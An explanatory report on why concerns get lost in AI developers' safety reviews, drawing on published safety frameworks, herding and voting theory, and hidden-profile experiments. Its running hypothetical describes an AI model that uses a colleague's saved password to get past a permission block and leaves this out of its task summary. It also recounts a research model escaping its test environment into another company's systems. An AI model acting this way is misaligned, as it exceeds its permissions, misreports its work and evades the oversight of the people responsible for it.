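# Information pooling failures in AI developers' safety reviews and release decisions

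## How a release decision is made, and where a concern can be lost

An AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains large AI models and offers them for use. Before a release, many of its staff test the model for dangers, and a few executives then decide whether to go ahead. Together, the testers usually know much more about the model than any of the executives. Information pooling means bringing together what the members of a group know, so that the decision reflects all of it. Pooling fails when someone in the company knows something relevant to the danger and the company decides without taking it into account.

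It is hard to measure how often concerns are lost, because a concern that nobody voiced leaves no record. It is easier to work out where in the process they could be lost. The release decision here means the decision to make a model available to the developer's own staff or to the public. The safety review is the testing, reporting and deliberation inside the company that should inform that decision.

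### From training to release

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' written safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies have much in common, including a timetable for testing (during training, before release and after release) and some form of internal and external oversight. Most of the detail below comes from OpenAI, which has published a fairly full account of how it decides on releases.

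Testing starts with automated evaluations, in which software scores the model on fixed sets of questions or tasks. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality among the qualities OpenAI tests this way. For the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold score for each automated test in advance. If a model reaches that score, staff must consider whether it has become dangerous. If the scores leave doubt, specialists investigate further, for example with laboratory studies.

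Experts inside and outside the company also do red teaming, in which they try to make the model misbehave. In hands-on testing, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff spend time with the model and judge how it behaves. The company then runs an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new model while the rest keep the old one, and staff compare ratings and usage between the two groups.

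Some of these tests carry more weight than others. In spring 2025, the safety evaluations that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while measurements of deception were used more to track progress. The company promised to change this after it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model.

Staff often get a model before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, according to a detailed Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During internal deployment, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Each model therefore involves at least two release decisions, one to staff and one to the public, and in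 this account the outside testing and the published safety report come with the public release.

Someone then has to write all this up for people who were not there. At OpenAI, staff compile the test results, with any observations that affect their meaning, into one report, and describe the planned safeguards and remaining risk in another. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the equivalent is a Risk Report, which includes the company's reasoning for going ahead, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A safety case, used in aviation and nuclear power, is more demanding: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the existing reports presumably fall short of them.

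The reports go to an advisory group. OpenAI's consists of company leaders from different departments, who can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, according to GovAI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that chooses some of the company's directors) must approve the Risk Report in certain cases. One is when the argument for proceeding rests partly on the model adding little to existing risk. Anthropic also briefs the Trust regularly.

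The details of this process keep changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI had begun to rewrite its framework. But any version will probably still have many people testing, a few writing summaries, and one or two deciding.

### Why no one person has the whole picture

Part of the reason is ordinary division of labour. People who test whether a model gives help with pathogens do not usually work on computer security, and neither team may know what the people who trained the model changed last week. Reorganisations can scatter knowledge further. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

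Secrecy also makes concerns easier to lose, though there are decent reasons for it. A developer that fears theft will restrict who can use an unreleased model, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* limits such access to authorised personnel. As a result, a tester who sees something odd may have no way to find out whether a colleague elsewhere saw it too. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results, with limits for sensitive material, but a summary may omit oddities that seemed unimportant. Outside assessors face a similar problem. In November 2026, four organisations took up places inside the company under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They bring an outside perspective, but each may also learn something that doesn't reach the others or OpenAI's own staff.

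Reviews can also be short of time. An unnamed OpenAI representative acknowledged that the company had compressed the safety review of GPT-4o in 2024, according to techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*, a copy of a press article, though a named spokesperson insisted that the launch "didn't cut corners". More frequent releases also push developers towards automated tests, and OpenAI gives this faster pace as a reason for building evaluations that scale.

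Automated tests can miss things that a reader would catch. In a hypothetical case, a developer hires a contractor to read transcripts of a new model doing office tasks on a computer. In two of 400 transcripts, the model encounters a file it has no permission to open, finds a colleague's saved password, uses it to finish the job, and doesn't mention the password in its closing summary. The automated evaluation checks only whether the finished work is correct, so it counts both runs as successes.

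Two in 400 is 0.5 per cent. If users set the model a million such tasks a day, that rate would mean 5,000 stolen passwords a day. But two cases are thin evidence. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 1.8 per cent, or 600 to 18,000 passwords a day, and even that range assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones.

Two colleagues each know another relevant fact. A training engineer knows that recent training rewarded the model for finishing tasks and never compared its summaries with its actions. A sales manager knows that the first large customer keeps saved passwords on every machine. The three facts together make a good argument for delaying the release, but nobody knows all three, and each looks tolerable on its own.

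The contractor's transcripts are unique information, which only one or very few members of a group have before discussion starts. The model's excellent score and its launch date are common information, which every member already has. In a release decision, the reassuring facts tend to be common information because scores are shared much more widely than individual transcripts.

Junior members also need to be distinguished from minority members. A junior member has little rank, tenure or formal authority, while a minority member holds a view or evidence that few others in the group share. The contractor is both. A chief scientist who alone believes the model is unsafe is a minority member despite having high rank, and a new tester who shares everyone else's confidence is junior but in the majority. The chief scientist will get into the meeting because of rank but won't necessarily persuade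 anyone there, so a measure that helps junior staff speak may do nothing for a lone senior dissenter.

### Four points of loss

A release decision has four points of loss, stages where a concern can drop out. The contractor's transcripts could be lost at any of them.

The concern may go unnoticed because the contractor has ninety seconds per transcript and reads only the closing summaries, which don't mention the password. Or the contractor may see the password and take it for a clever workaround. Something similar happened on a larger scale in July 2026, when an OpenAI research model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The monitoring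 therefore produced no warning that anyone could have suppressed.

A concern may go unspoken even when nobody has threatened the person who has it. For example, a contractor might see something alarming and tell no one because their contract is up for renewal in two weeks, the reporting form has boxes for accuracy and tone but none for what they saw, and they assume the permanent staff already know.

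A concern may get lost on the way up. The contractor writes to a team lead, who opens a ticket. An engineer merges the ticket with forty others under "occasional permission workarounds", and somewhere around this step the detail about the password is lost. The person writing the report for the advisory group has one page for this kind of behaviour and writes "no blocking issues". Each of these people sensibly shortened the message and believes it got through.

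The advisory group may also discount a concern that reaches it. This time the report has a clear paragraph about the password, with both transcripts attached. A member of the group says that two runs from a contractor who doesn't know the system probably reflect a badly configured test. The automated score is excellent, nobody opens the transcripts, and the meeting moves on.

Discounting is the hardest of the four to judge because some of it is justified. Two transcripts are weak evidence, and tests do get misconfigured. A concern is lost when reviewers give the evidence less weight than it deserves because of who brought it or how poorly it fits the other evidence, when an engineer could have checked it by rerunning the task that afternoon.

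The chance that a concern gets through every stage is *n × s × t × w*, where *n* is the chance that someone notices a danger, *s* that a person who noticed it speaks, *t* that a spoken concern reaches the decision makers intact, and *w* that they then weigh it properly. If each chance were 80 per cent, an invented figure, the product would be 41 per cent, so a company that does fairly well at every stage would still lose most concerns held by only one person. If three people rather than one had seen such transcripts, and their reports fared independently, the chance that at least one got through would be about 79 per cent.

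The same arithmetic gives developers a reason to find the weakest stage before fixing anything. If only 20 per cent of people who notice a danger speak up, and each of the other three stages still passes on 80 per cent of concerns, about 10 per cent of concerns get through. Perfect testing would raise that to 13 per cent, while getting everyone who notices a danger to speak up would raise it to 51 per cent.

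### When the concern arrives and the release goes ahead anyway

Suppose the concern is not lost at any step. The advisory group opens the transcripts and asks for a rerun. Engineers repeat the tasks 2,000 times, find the behaviour in eleven runs, and report this in plain words, together with what the training engineer and the sales manager know. The group recommends a delay. The chief executive reads the report, talks to the contractor, and agrees that the behaviour is real, but still releases the model on schedule. The chief executive reasons that activity logs will expose most cases and that the company would lose its largest customer if it delayed.

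An override is a decision to proceed by people who heard and understood the concern. It may be reckless or a fair judgement of the risks, but either way, information pooling did not fail. OpenAI's process explicitly allows such decisions, since accepting leftover risk is part of the chief executive's job. OpenAI also commits to documenting why it finds a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that reasoning. This record helps an investigator tell whether a concern was overridden or lost.

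Without one, it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a concern was overridden or lost. A rough test is whether the decision maker could have described the concern in terms the contractor would accept. If an executive could have done so and went ahead anyway, they overrode it, but if they remember only "some contractor thing about permissions", the concern was lost. When an executive sets a schedule too short for testers to finish, the result is still a pooling failure under the definition used here, because the executive never heard the particular concern, but the executive is to blame for it.

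The distinction matters in practice because the remedies have little in common.

| What happened to the concern | What an investigator would find | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed | Transcripts on file that nobody read closely | More reading time; tests that examine conduct as well as results |
| Unspoken | Private notes or memories, and no report | A safe, obvious place to report; reviewers who ask |
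| Lost on the way up | A plain early report, then a vague line in the summary | Original evidence attached; a direct route to the advisory group |
| Discounted | A full account in the meeting papers, and no attempt to check it | A rerun of the test; a look at the evidence before its source |
| Overridden | A full account, and a decision maker who can explain the choice | Someone else with the power to refuse; different incentives |

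Each remedy addresses only some of the ways a concern can be lost. A confidential hotline might help a contractor who is afraid to mention the password, but a contractor who never noticed it would need something else, such as a larger testing budget. Some of OpenAI's proposals for training runs are similarly specific. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company wants a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. This helps keep alerts from being lost before they reach senior staff, but a contractor's email would need a separate rule. The company also wants several senior managers to review the safety case for a run, each with the power to veto it. A veto can stop others from overriding a concern, but only if one of those managers has heard the concern and shares it.

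In the invented case, better pooling would not have changed the chief executive's decision, because the chief executive already had the transcripts, the rerun and the advice. Blaming that decision on poor pooling would be a mistake, and the opposite mistake is just as easy to make. After an accident, people may replace a chief executive for ignoring a warning that never got past someone three levels below, and keep using the form that had no box for it.

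## What theory predicts about groups that pool private evidence

Judging whether a group weighed a concern properly requires some idea of how much weight the concern deserved. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives that weight if someone can put numbers on the evidence. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that 5 per cent of new AI models have a serious flaw. Everyone in the safety review knows that this model passed a test that a flawed model is only a quarter as likely to pass as a sound one. One tester also has transcripts like the contractor's, which a flawed model is 30 times as likely to produce as a sound one. To combine these likelihood ratios, 1/4 and 30, a reviewer converts the 5 per cent into odds of 1 to 19 and multiplies the odds by both. Suppose also that the company should stop a release when the risk of a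 serious flaw exceeds 10 per cent, which makes sense if releasing a flawed model is nine times as bad as needlessly delaying a sound one.

| What the group takes into account | Odds of a serious flaw | Risk | Decision at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test alone | 1 to 76 | 1.3% | Release |
| The test and the transcripts | 30 to 76 | 28% | Stop |
| The transcripts, with the test counted five times | 30 to 19,456 | 0.15% | Release |

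The transcripts should change the decision. Even if the group cut the transcripts' ratio from 30 to 9, it would still be right to stop. In the last row, five reviewers each report feeling reassured, and the chair treats this as five separate pieces of good news, although all five are relying on the same test. The group has listened to everything the tester had to say, yet it estimates a lower risk than it would have without the transcripts.

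Economists and psychologists have proposed several explanations for how a group of sensible people can reach a wrong estimate. Most of these explanations don't depend on anyone being afraid to speak.

### Why widely known facts come up more often

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) starts from the observation that people in a meeting mention only a sample of what they know. A fact is therefore more likely to come up when more people know it. If *n* people know it, and each independently mentions it with probability *p*, the chance that it comes up is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

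If each person who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it (*p* = 0.3), a fact that six people know comes up 88 per cent of the time, and a fact that one person knows comes up 30 per cent. Common information therefore has a large advantage over unique information even if every member is equally talkative and nobody holds anything back. If the only person who knows a fact isn't in the meeting, as would be true of the contractor in most companies, the fact can't come up. Giving the transcripts to three people who will attend, and who read them, would raise the chance from zero to 66 per cent.

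Stasser and Titus add a second bias, towards whatever the members already prefer. People recall facts that support their preference more easily, and they feel they are supposed to argue for it. Their three-person example is easily adapted to a release decision. Seven equally convincing arguments favour delay and four favour release. All three reviewers know the four arguments for release and one for delay. Each also knows two more arguments for delay that the other two have never heard. So every reviewer arrives with four arguments for release and three for delay, and prefers release.

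At *p* = 0.3, members will raise on average about 2.6 arguments for release and 2.5 for delay, so the discussion will sound evenly balanced even though the full evidence contains seven arguments for delay and four for release. Members' existing preferences should then tilt the discussion towards release. Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better when members start out disagreeing, since disagreement prompts a more thorough search. Their experiment, in which students chose among candidates, broadly fitted the theory.

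The formula is crude because it treats *p* as fixed. A chair who asks each person directly what they have seen might raise *p* to 0.8, and then even a fact that only one person knows will usually come up. The formula also covers only whether a fact is mentioned, and a group may hear a fact and still give it too little weight.

### Speaking in turn

The order in which people decide also matters. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who decide one after another and see what earlier people decided but not why. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar theory the same year.

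In the simplest version, applied to a review, the AI model is equally likely to be flawed or sound, and each reviewer has private evidence that points the right way two times in three. The first reviewer follows that evidence. The second repeats the first verdict if their own evidence agrees with it, and otherwise tosses a coin, because the two pieces of evidence cancel out. If both approve the release and the third reviewer has worrying evidence, the third should still approve, because the first must have had reassuring evidence and the second probably did. The fourth reviewer can work out that the third would have approved either way, so the fourth learns nothing from that verdict and faces the same choice as the third did. The fourth and all later reviewers therefore approve whatever their private evidence, which is called an informational cascade.

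At this level of accuracy, 78 per cent of groups are in a cascade by the time the third reviewer speaks, and about 29 per cent of cascades settle on the wrong answer. A single reviewer working alone would be wrong 33 per cent of the time, so the rest of the group adds very little accuracy. If eleven reviewers shared their evidence and went with the majority of it, they would be wrong about 12 per cent of the time.

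If the first two reviewers in line approve, the odds that the AI model is sound are 2.5 to 1. Twenty approvals in a row give the same odds, because only the first two carried any information. The theory assumes that reviewers know this, but a chief executive looking at twenty signatures may not, and may count each one as separate evidence.

Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little evidence. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' account, a little new public information can reverse one, and people who could see earlier evidence as well as earlier decisions would eventually correct a mistaken one. For a safety review, this suggests having reviewers share their evidence along with their verdicts, or give their verdicts before hearing anyone else's. The theory doesn't consider rank, but if senior people speak first, their verdicts are the ones others will copy.

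Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in the laboratory in the 1990s. They chose one of two urns at random. Two thirds of the balls in one urn carried one label, and two thirds in the other carried a different label. Each participant privately saw one ball, then announced a guess about which urn it came from and earned money if the guess was correct. When the early guesses agreed, later participants usually followed them even if their own ball pointed to the other urn. *Information Cascades* (Hung and Plott, 2001) replicated these experiments and found that substantial cascades also formed when people were rewarded for agreeing with others, as some workplaces in effect do.

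Cascades also seem to occur outside the laboratory. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, includes evidence that patients waiting for a transplant refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so.

The cascade model only partly fits the case of the tester with the transcripts. In the simple version, everyone's evidence is equally strong, with a likelihood ratio of 2, but a tester whose evidence has a ratio of 30 would be right to object even after twenty approvals. Cascades better explain how several reviewers with mild doubts all come to sign than how a company loses one alarming finding.

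### Votes and vetoes

In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) found that even when all voters want the better option, it may not be rational for all of them to vote according to their own evidence. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out in 1998 what this implies for juries that must be unanimous to convict. A company might adopt a similar rule, letting any one reviewer block a release, in the hope of protecting a lone objector.

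The reasoning is that a vote matters only when it changes the result. Suppose five reviewers have the same 5 per cent starting risk and 10 per cent threshold as before, but no common test, and each has private evidence that is right three times in four. A reviewer whose evidence is worrying puts the risk at 13.6 per cent, so on her own she would block the release. But if everyone has a veto, her vote changes the result only when the other four approve. If they approve because their evidence is reassuring, the risk given all five pieces of evidence is about 0.2 per cent, and she ought to approve too.

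That would be fine if she were the only one worried, but the others can reason the same way. If three of the five have worrying evidence, the true risk is back at 13.6 per cent, and all three might still approve. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's analysis, jurors under a unanimity rule sometimes vote to convict against their own evidence, so a rule meant to protect innocent defendants can convict more of them.

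If blocking instead takes three votes out of five, the worried reviewer's vote matters only when the other four split evenly. Their evidence then cancels out, so she can safely vote according to her own. In this example, majority voting makes the best use of the group's evidence, although a lone objector can no longer block.

People behave somewhat like this. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested groups of three and six under majority and unanimity rules. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their private information pointed to innocence.

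The case against vetoes is weaker when people can discuss their evidence. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) models jurors who either talk before voting or face a mistrial if they can't agree. Under fairly general conditions, it is then rational for jurors to vote honestly, and requiring unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other voting rule. A safety review is much more like this jury than a silent ballot, since reviewers can discuss what they found and ask for a rerun. OpenAI's proposal to give several senior managers a veto over a training run therefore looks defensible on this theory, provided that the managers compare their evidence before they decide. Discussion helps less when reviewers disagree about how much risk is acceptable, because a reviewer who would stop a release at a 2 per cent risk has a reason to exaggerate the danger to colleagues who would stop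 it only at 20 per cent.

### Reporting what the superior expects

Voting theory assumes that reviewers care only about getting the decision right, but most employees also care about their careers. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who want to look able. Able managers receive useful evidence and less able ones receive noise, but no manager knows whether they are able. Employers judge ability from managers' choices and the results. A manager whose evidence contradicts an earlier manager's choice may still copy that choice.

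Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that reputational herding can occur even if able managers don't tend to make similar mistakes. Scharfstein and Stein had thought this tendency was necessary because it makes a disagreement reflect badly on both managers. But the first manager's choice makes one outcome look more likely, and the second manager, who wants events to prove them right, bets on that outcome. If the line of managers is long enough, someone is certain to start herding eventually, even if everyone's evidence is independent.

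The effect could be strong in safety testing because serious flaws are rare. In the worked example, the risk given the transcripts is 28 per cent. A tester who must answer "safe" or "unsafe", and who mainly wants to be proved right, will answer "safe", because that answer is correct 72 per cent of the time. Yet the company should stop the release once the risk reaches 10 per cent. Asking for a probability instead of a verdict would help, but maybe not enough. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), experts who want to seem well informed can credibly pass on only part of what they know. Their theory also leaves out that if the company listens to a warning and cancels the release, the tester may never be proved right.

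Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considered an employee who reports to a boss. As Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes the problem, the boss wants an estimate of some quantity and already has a rough idea of it, while the employee can find out more by working harder. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, the boss can judge the employee's work only by how close the answer comes to the boss's own rough idea. The employee therefore has a reason to guess what the boss thinks and move the answer towards it. If a tester believes the risk is 28 per cent but has heard the head of the project put it at 1 per cent, reporting 5 per cent would make the tester look more competent than reporting 28 per cent.

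In this model, employees conform because the boss tries to reward honest work, not because the boss is vindictive. Prendergast concluded that a company might do better to give up incentive pay to keep its employees honest. Two other remedies follow from the model. Executives could keep their opinions private until the reports are in, because testers can't adjust their reports towards an opinion they don't know. The company could also check testers' estimates against what happened after release, so that it no longer has to judge them by the boss's opinion. How far employees in real workplaces stay silent out of fear is a separate, empirical question.

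### False alarms and unknown weights

These theories mostly assume that someone has already noticed a problem, so they don't cover the contractor who reads only the closing summaries. They also make it easy to overlook the drawbacks of speaking up. The sampling formula, for instance, includes no penalty for raising a fact that turns out to be irrelevant.

Adding numbers to the worked example shows what such a penalty might look like. Suppose 20 per cent of flawed AI models and 80 per cent of sound ones pass the common test, and alarming transcripts turn up for 60 per cent of flawed models and 2 per cent of sound ones. These rates match the ratios of 1/4 and 30. Of 1,000 models, 50 are flawed and 950 are sound. Ten of the flawed models and 760 of the sound ones pass the test. Testers then find alarming transcripts for six of those ten and about fifteen of those 760. A company that stopped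 every time it saw such transcripts would halt 21 releases, about fifteen of them releases of sound models.

If a flawed release does nine times as much harm as a needless delay, delaying is still worthwhile, because it avoids 54 units of harm and causes 15. If a flawed release does only twice as much harm, delaying avoids 12 units and still causes 15, so the company should release despite the transcripts. An executive who takes that view and explains it is making an override. If false alarms are frequent, reviewers could also learn over time to take alarms less seriously.

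Pooling can also weaken the case of the person with the concern. If two colleagues independently read comparable sets of transcripts and found nothing, their results would, at the same invented rates, lower the risk from 28 to about 6 per cent, which is below the threshold. A group that heard only from the tester would then stop a release that the full evidence supported. This holds only if the colleagues actually read the transcripts and found nothing, which their silence in a meeting doesn't establish.

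The 30 is the hardest number to find in practice. Nobody has collected transcripts from hundreds of AI models already known to be flawed or sound, so reviewers have to guess how telling such transcripts are. A reviewer who guesses 5 calculates a risk of 6 per cent and votes to release, while one who guesses 100 calculates 57 per cent and votes to stop. Both have read the same pages and done the arithmetic correctly, but the one who voted to stop may well believe that nobody listened.

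## Laboratory experiments with hidden profiles

Experimenters can decide in advance how much each fact counts and who will know it, which no AI developer can do. They can therefore tell whether a group chose badly because it failed to pool what its members knew. The usual test is a hidden profile, a task in which the information all members share favours a worse option and only the pooled facts reveal the best one. Psychologists have run such tests since 1985, mostly with students choosing between fictional job candidates, and most groups fail them.

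### What each member sees

*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2009) describes an experiment with a small hidden profile. Groups of four students chose among candidates for office, and each member earned $2 for every good fact about the group's choice, minus $1 for every bad one. The table leaves out a third candidate, who was worth $2 based on any one member's information.

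| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| All four members know | 3 bad facts | 3 good facts |
| Only member 1 knows | 1 good fact | 1 bad fact |
| Only member 2 knows | 1 good fact | 1 bad fact |
| Only member 3 knows | 1 good fact | 1 bad fact |
| Only member 4 knows | 1 good fact | 1 bad fact |
| Value on any one member's facts | −$1 | $5 |
| Value on all the facts | $5 | $2 |

Each member can do the sum correctly and still get the wrong answer. The group needs all four members to share what they know, because if only three do, A and B tie at $3. In a safety review, B would be the release. Everyone has seen its good test scores, but each tester's notes contain a different worry.

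The researchers used this layout in two rounds of eight groups each. Ten of the sixteen groups chose B and only four chose A.

### The original experiment

Stasser and Titus invented the method with 228 students at Miami University in Ohio, who met in groups of four to choose a student body president. The researchers described each of three candidates with 16 facts, such as hobbies, grades and views on dormitory visiting hours. Other students had rated the facts beforehand. Candidate A had eight good points, B and C had four each, and each candidate had four bad points.

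In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read only two of A's eight good points and all four of its bad ones, but all of B's good points and only one of its bad ones. In a third set of groups, two members read descriptions that favored B and two read descriptions that favored C. The members of every group still had all the facts between them.

| How the facts fell | Members preferring A before discussion | Groups choosing A |
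|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 67% | 83% (15 of 18) |
| Everyone's facts favoured B | 25% | 24% (5 of 21) |
| Half the members' facts favoured B, half favoured C | 21% | 12% (2 of 17) |

The students knew that their descriptions might be incomplete and that others might have read something different, but talking didn't help them. Where everyone's facts favoured B, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61 per cent before the discussion to 75 per cent after it. In the groups with scattered facts, members left remembering more of the winner's good points, which most of them had known from the start.

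All seven groups that chose A despite the scattered facts had at least two members who already favoured A, so discussion probably did not uncover the best candidate in any of them. Groups split between B and C did no better than the rest, contrary to the prediction that disagreement would help.

"Best" here meant having the most points that other students liked. That standard was slightly loose, and one in six fully informed groups disagreed, but this can't account for a drop from 83 per cent to 18 per cent across the two conditions with scattered facts.

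### How strong the effect is

The result has held up well. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of 3,189 groups and found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups with full information.

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) covered 72 studies, including some of working teams. Teams that discussed more unique information tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.50 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation with performance was 0.32 for general openness, meaning how freely a team talked about its work. A team can therefore talk a great deal and still leave out the facts that matter. For objective outcomes such as profit or a simulation score, the correlation was 0.21 for all kinds of information sharing together, though that figure rests on only eight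 results.

They also found that teams discussed more information when members were similar, and when more of them could have reached the right answer alone. So the teams that had the most to gain from sharing information shared the least. This is discouraging for a safety review, which brings together people from different departments because they know different things.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups spent more time on common facts than on unique ones, a large gap of 1.38 standard deviations. In 2010, Reimer, Reimer and Czienskowski combined 45 results from 20 publications and also found that groups favoured common facts, but less than expected. The bias was smaller when groups had few options or less than half an hour to talk. It also tended to be smaller in hidden profiles than in tasks where the options were equally attractive.

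The last of these findings is hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation, that groups fail at hidden profiles mainly because they discuss the wrong facts. If that were the main cause, we would expect the bias to be worst on hidden profiles. Something else must also contribute to the failures.

### Why the unique facts don't change the decision

Some unique facts go unmentioned, as the sampling formula predicts. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) recorded three-person groups choosing an airline pilot from four candidates. The groups mentioned 79 per cent of the common facts and 55 per cent of the unique ones. The effect on the decision depends on which facts are left out. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Only the amount of unique information they discussed affected how well they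 decided.

More time should help, because a group eventually runs out of common facts. In several experiments, Larson and colleagues found that unique facts made up more of the new material later in a discussion. But many groups stop before then. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) point out in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* that members often use the discussion to compare preferences, and once they agree, there seems little reason to go on exchanging facts. Members of one of the pilot-selection groups found that they all liked the same candidate, and chose that candidate without mentioning any facts.

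Even when someone mentions a unique fact, it gets less attention than a common one. The pilot-selection groups repeated each common fact 2.2 times on average and each unique fact 1.8 times. When a member mentions a common fact, others can confirm it. Psychologists call this social validation, and people rate confirmed facts as more accurate and more relevant. This is partly sensible, because a fact that three people remember is less likely to be a mistake than one that a single person remembers. But confirmation doesn't show how important a fact is, and people seem to treat it as though it did.

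### Judging new facts by an old preference

Even sharing every fact doesn't solve the problem. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, tested people individually. Each participant read some of the facts about several job candidates, then read the transcript of an invented discussion in which every remaining fact came up. Hardly anyone who had started with misleading facts found the best candidate. Participants rated facts that supported their first choice as better information than facts that contradicted it.

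The speakers in the invented transcript still confirmed each other's facts, so social validation might have explained the result. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) tested this by giving participants facts that favoured one inferior candidate while the speakers confirmed facts that favoured another. Most participants (58 per cent) kept their first choice, and only 19 per cent switched to the candidate whose good points the speakers had confirmed.

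Their other experiment replaced the transcript with three lists of facts about candidates for a professorship. Some participants read one list, named a favourite, and then received the other two lists. Four of these 16 participants (25 per cent) chose the best candidate. Others received all three lists at once and made a single decision, and 14 of 18 (78 per cent) chose correctly. The two conditions differed only in whether participants had first named a favourite on partial evidence. The samples are small, but the gap is hard to attribute to chance. Real three-person groups, with one list per member, chose the best candidate once in 15 attempts. Faulmüller and colleagues estimate that almost half of all groups would fail at such a task even if members exchanged everything and coordinated perfectly.

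This can happen without anyone being stubborn or dishonest. People examine evidence more closely when it contradicts what they already believe, so they find more flaws in it. A reviewer who already thinks a model is safe will ask whether the contractor's two transcripts came from a badly configured test, which is a fair question, but may never ask the same about the test the model passed.

Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt report in *Effects of consensus information and task demonstrability on preference-consistent information evaluation* that people who believed most of their group agreed with them judged unique facts with more bias towards their own preference than people in the minority did.

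This complicates one remedy for cascades, having reviewers give their verdicts independently, because each reviewer then commits on partial evidence, which caused the problem in Faulmüller's experiment. A developer could perhaps avoid both problems by circulating everyone's evidence before anyone writes down a verdict. Nicholson (2019) argues more generally in *Moving the Frame Forward* that researchers have concentrated on fixing the group and paid too little attention to the first choice each member brings to it.

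### Forgetting, and mistakes nobody can catch

Lightle and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation, that people can't remember what they read. In most of these experiments, members study their facts, hand back the sheet and discuss from memory. Lightle and colleagues repeated the 1985 design, but paid participants according to the candidate they chose and told them exactly what each kind of fact was worth. Payment made the students' first preferences much more uniform, but it didn't help the groups. Only 2 of 18 chose the best candidate, fewer than would be expected from guessing.

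The students had three minutes to study 30 facts, and on average could write down a third of them. By the researchers' calculation, they would have needed to remember 58 per cent to have an even chance, assuming they made no mistakes and shared everything. When the same students took their sheets into the discussion, all 12 groups got the answer right. (Those rounds came last, so practice may have contributed.)

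A second experiment, the source of the small hidden profile above, reduced the number of facts to 12 per person. Members remembered 85 per cent of them correctly, which should have let 78 per cent of groups succeed. Only 35 per cent did, about as many as would have succeeded by guessing. Yet members seemed to share the information they had. Groups filled in checklists together, and 93 per cent chose the candidate who ranked best or joint best on their own checklist.

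The list was often wrong because members misremembered about 13 per cent of the facts, for example by writing "good" for "bad". When someone got a common fact wrong, others usually noticed, and groups corrected 124 of 141 such errors. Nobody could correct an error about a unique fact, because nobody else had seen it. Since the unique facts favoured the best candidate, correcting only the common facts helped the weaker candidates. The researchers estimate that 67 per cent of groups would have chosen the best candidate if they had corrected errors about unique facts just as often.

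This also suggests that groups may dwell on common facts to sort out members' conflicting memories of them, which is a less damning explanation. It gives developers a reason to have two people read the same transcripts, and to attach them to the report so that others can check them.

Every group in Lightle's experiment succeeded when the facts were written down, but three-quarters of Faulmüller's participants failed with all the lists in front of them. This is probably because Lightle's students knew the dollar value of every fact and only had to add up. Faulmüller's participants had to decide for themselves how much it matters that a professor is helpful or won't allow interruptions in lectures, so their first preference could influence their judgment. A safety review is more like choosing a professor. Good records will keep reviewers from forgetting evidence, but reviewers will still have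 to decide how much two alarming transcripts should count.

### Rank, expertise and disagreement

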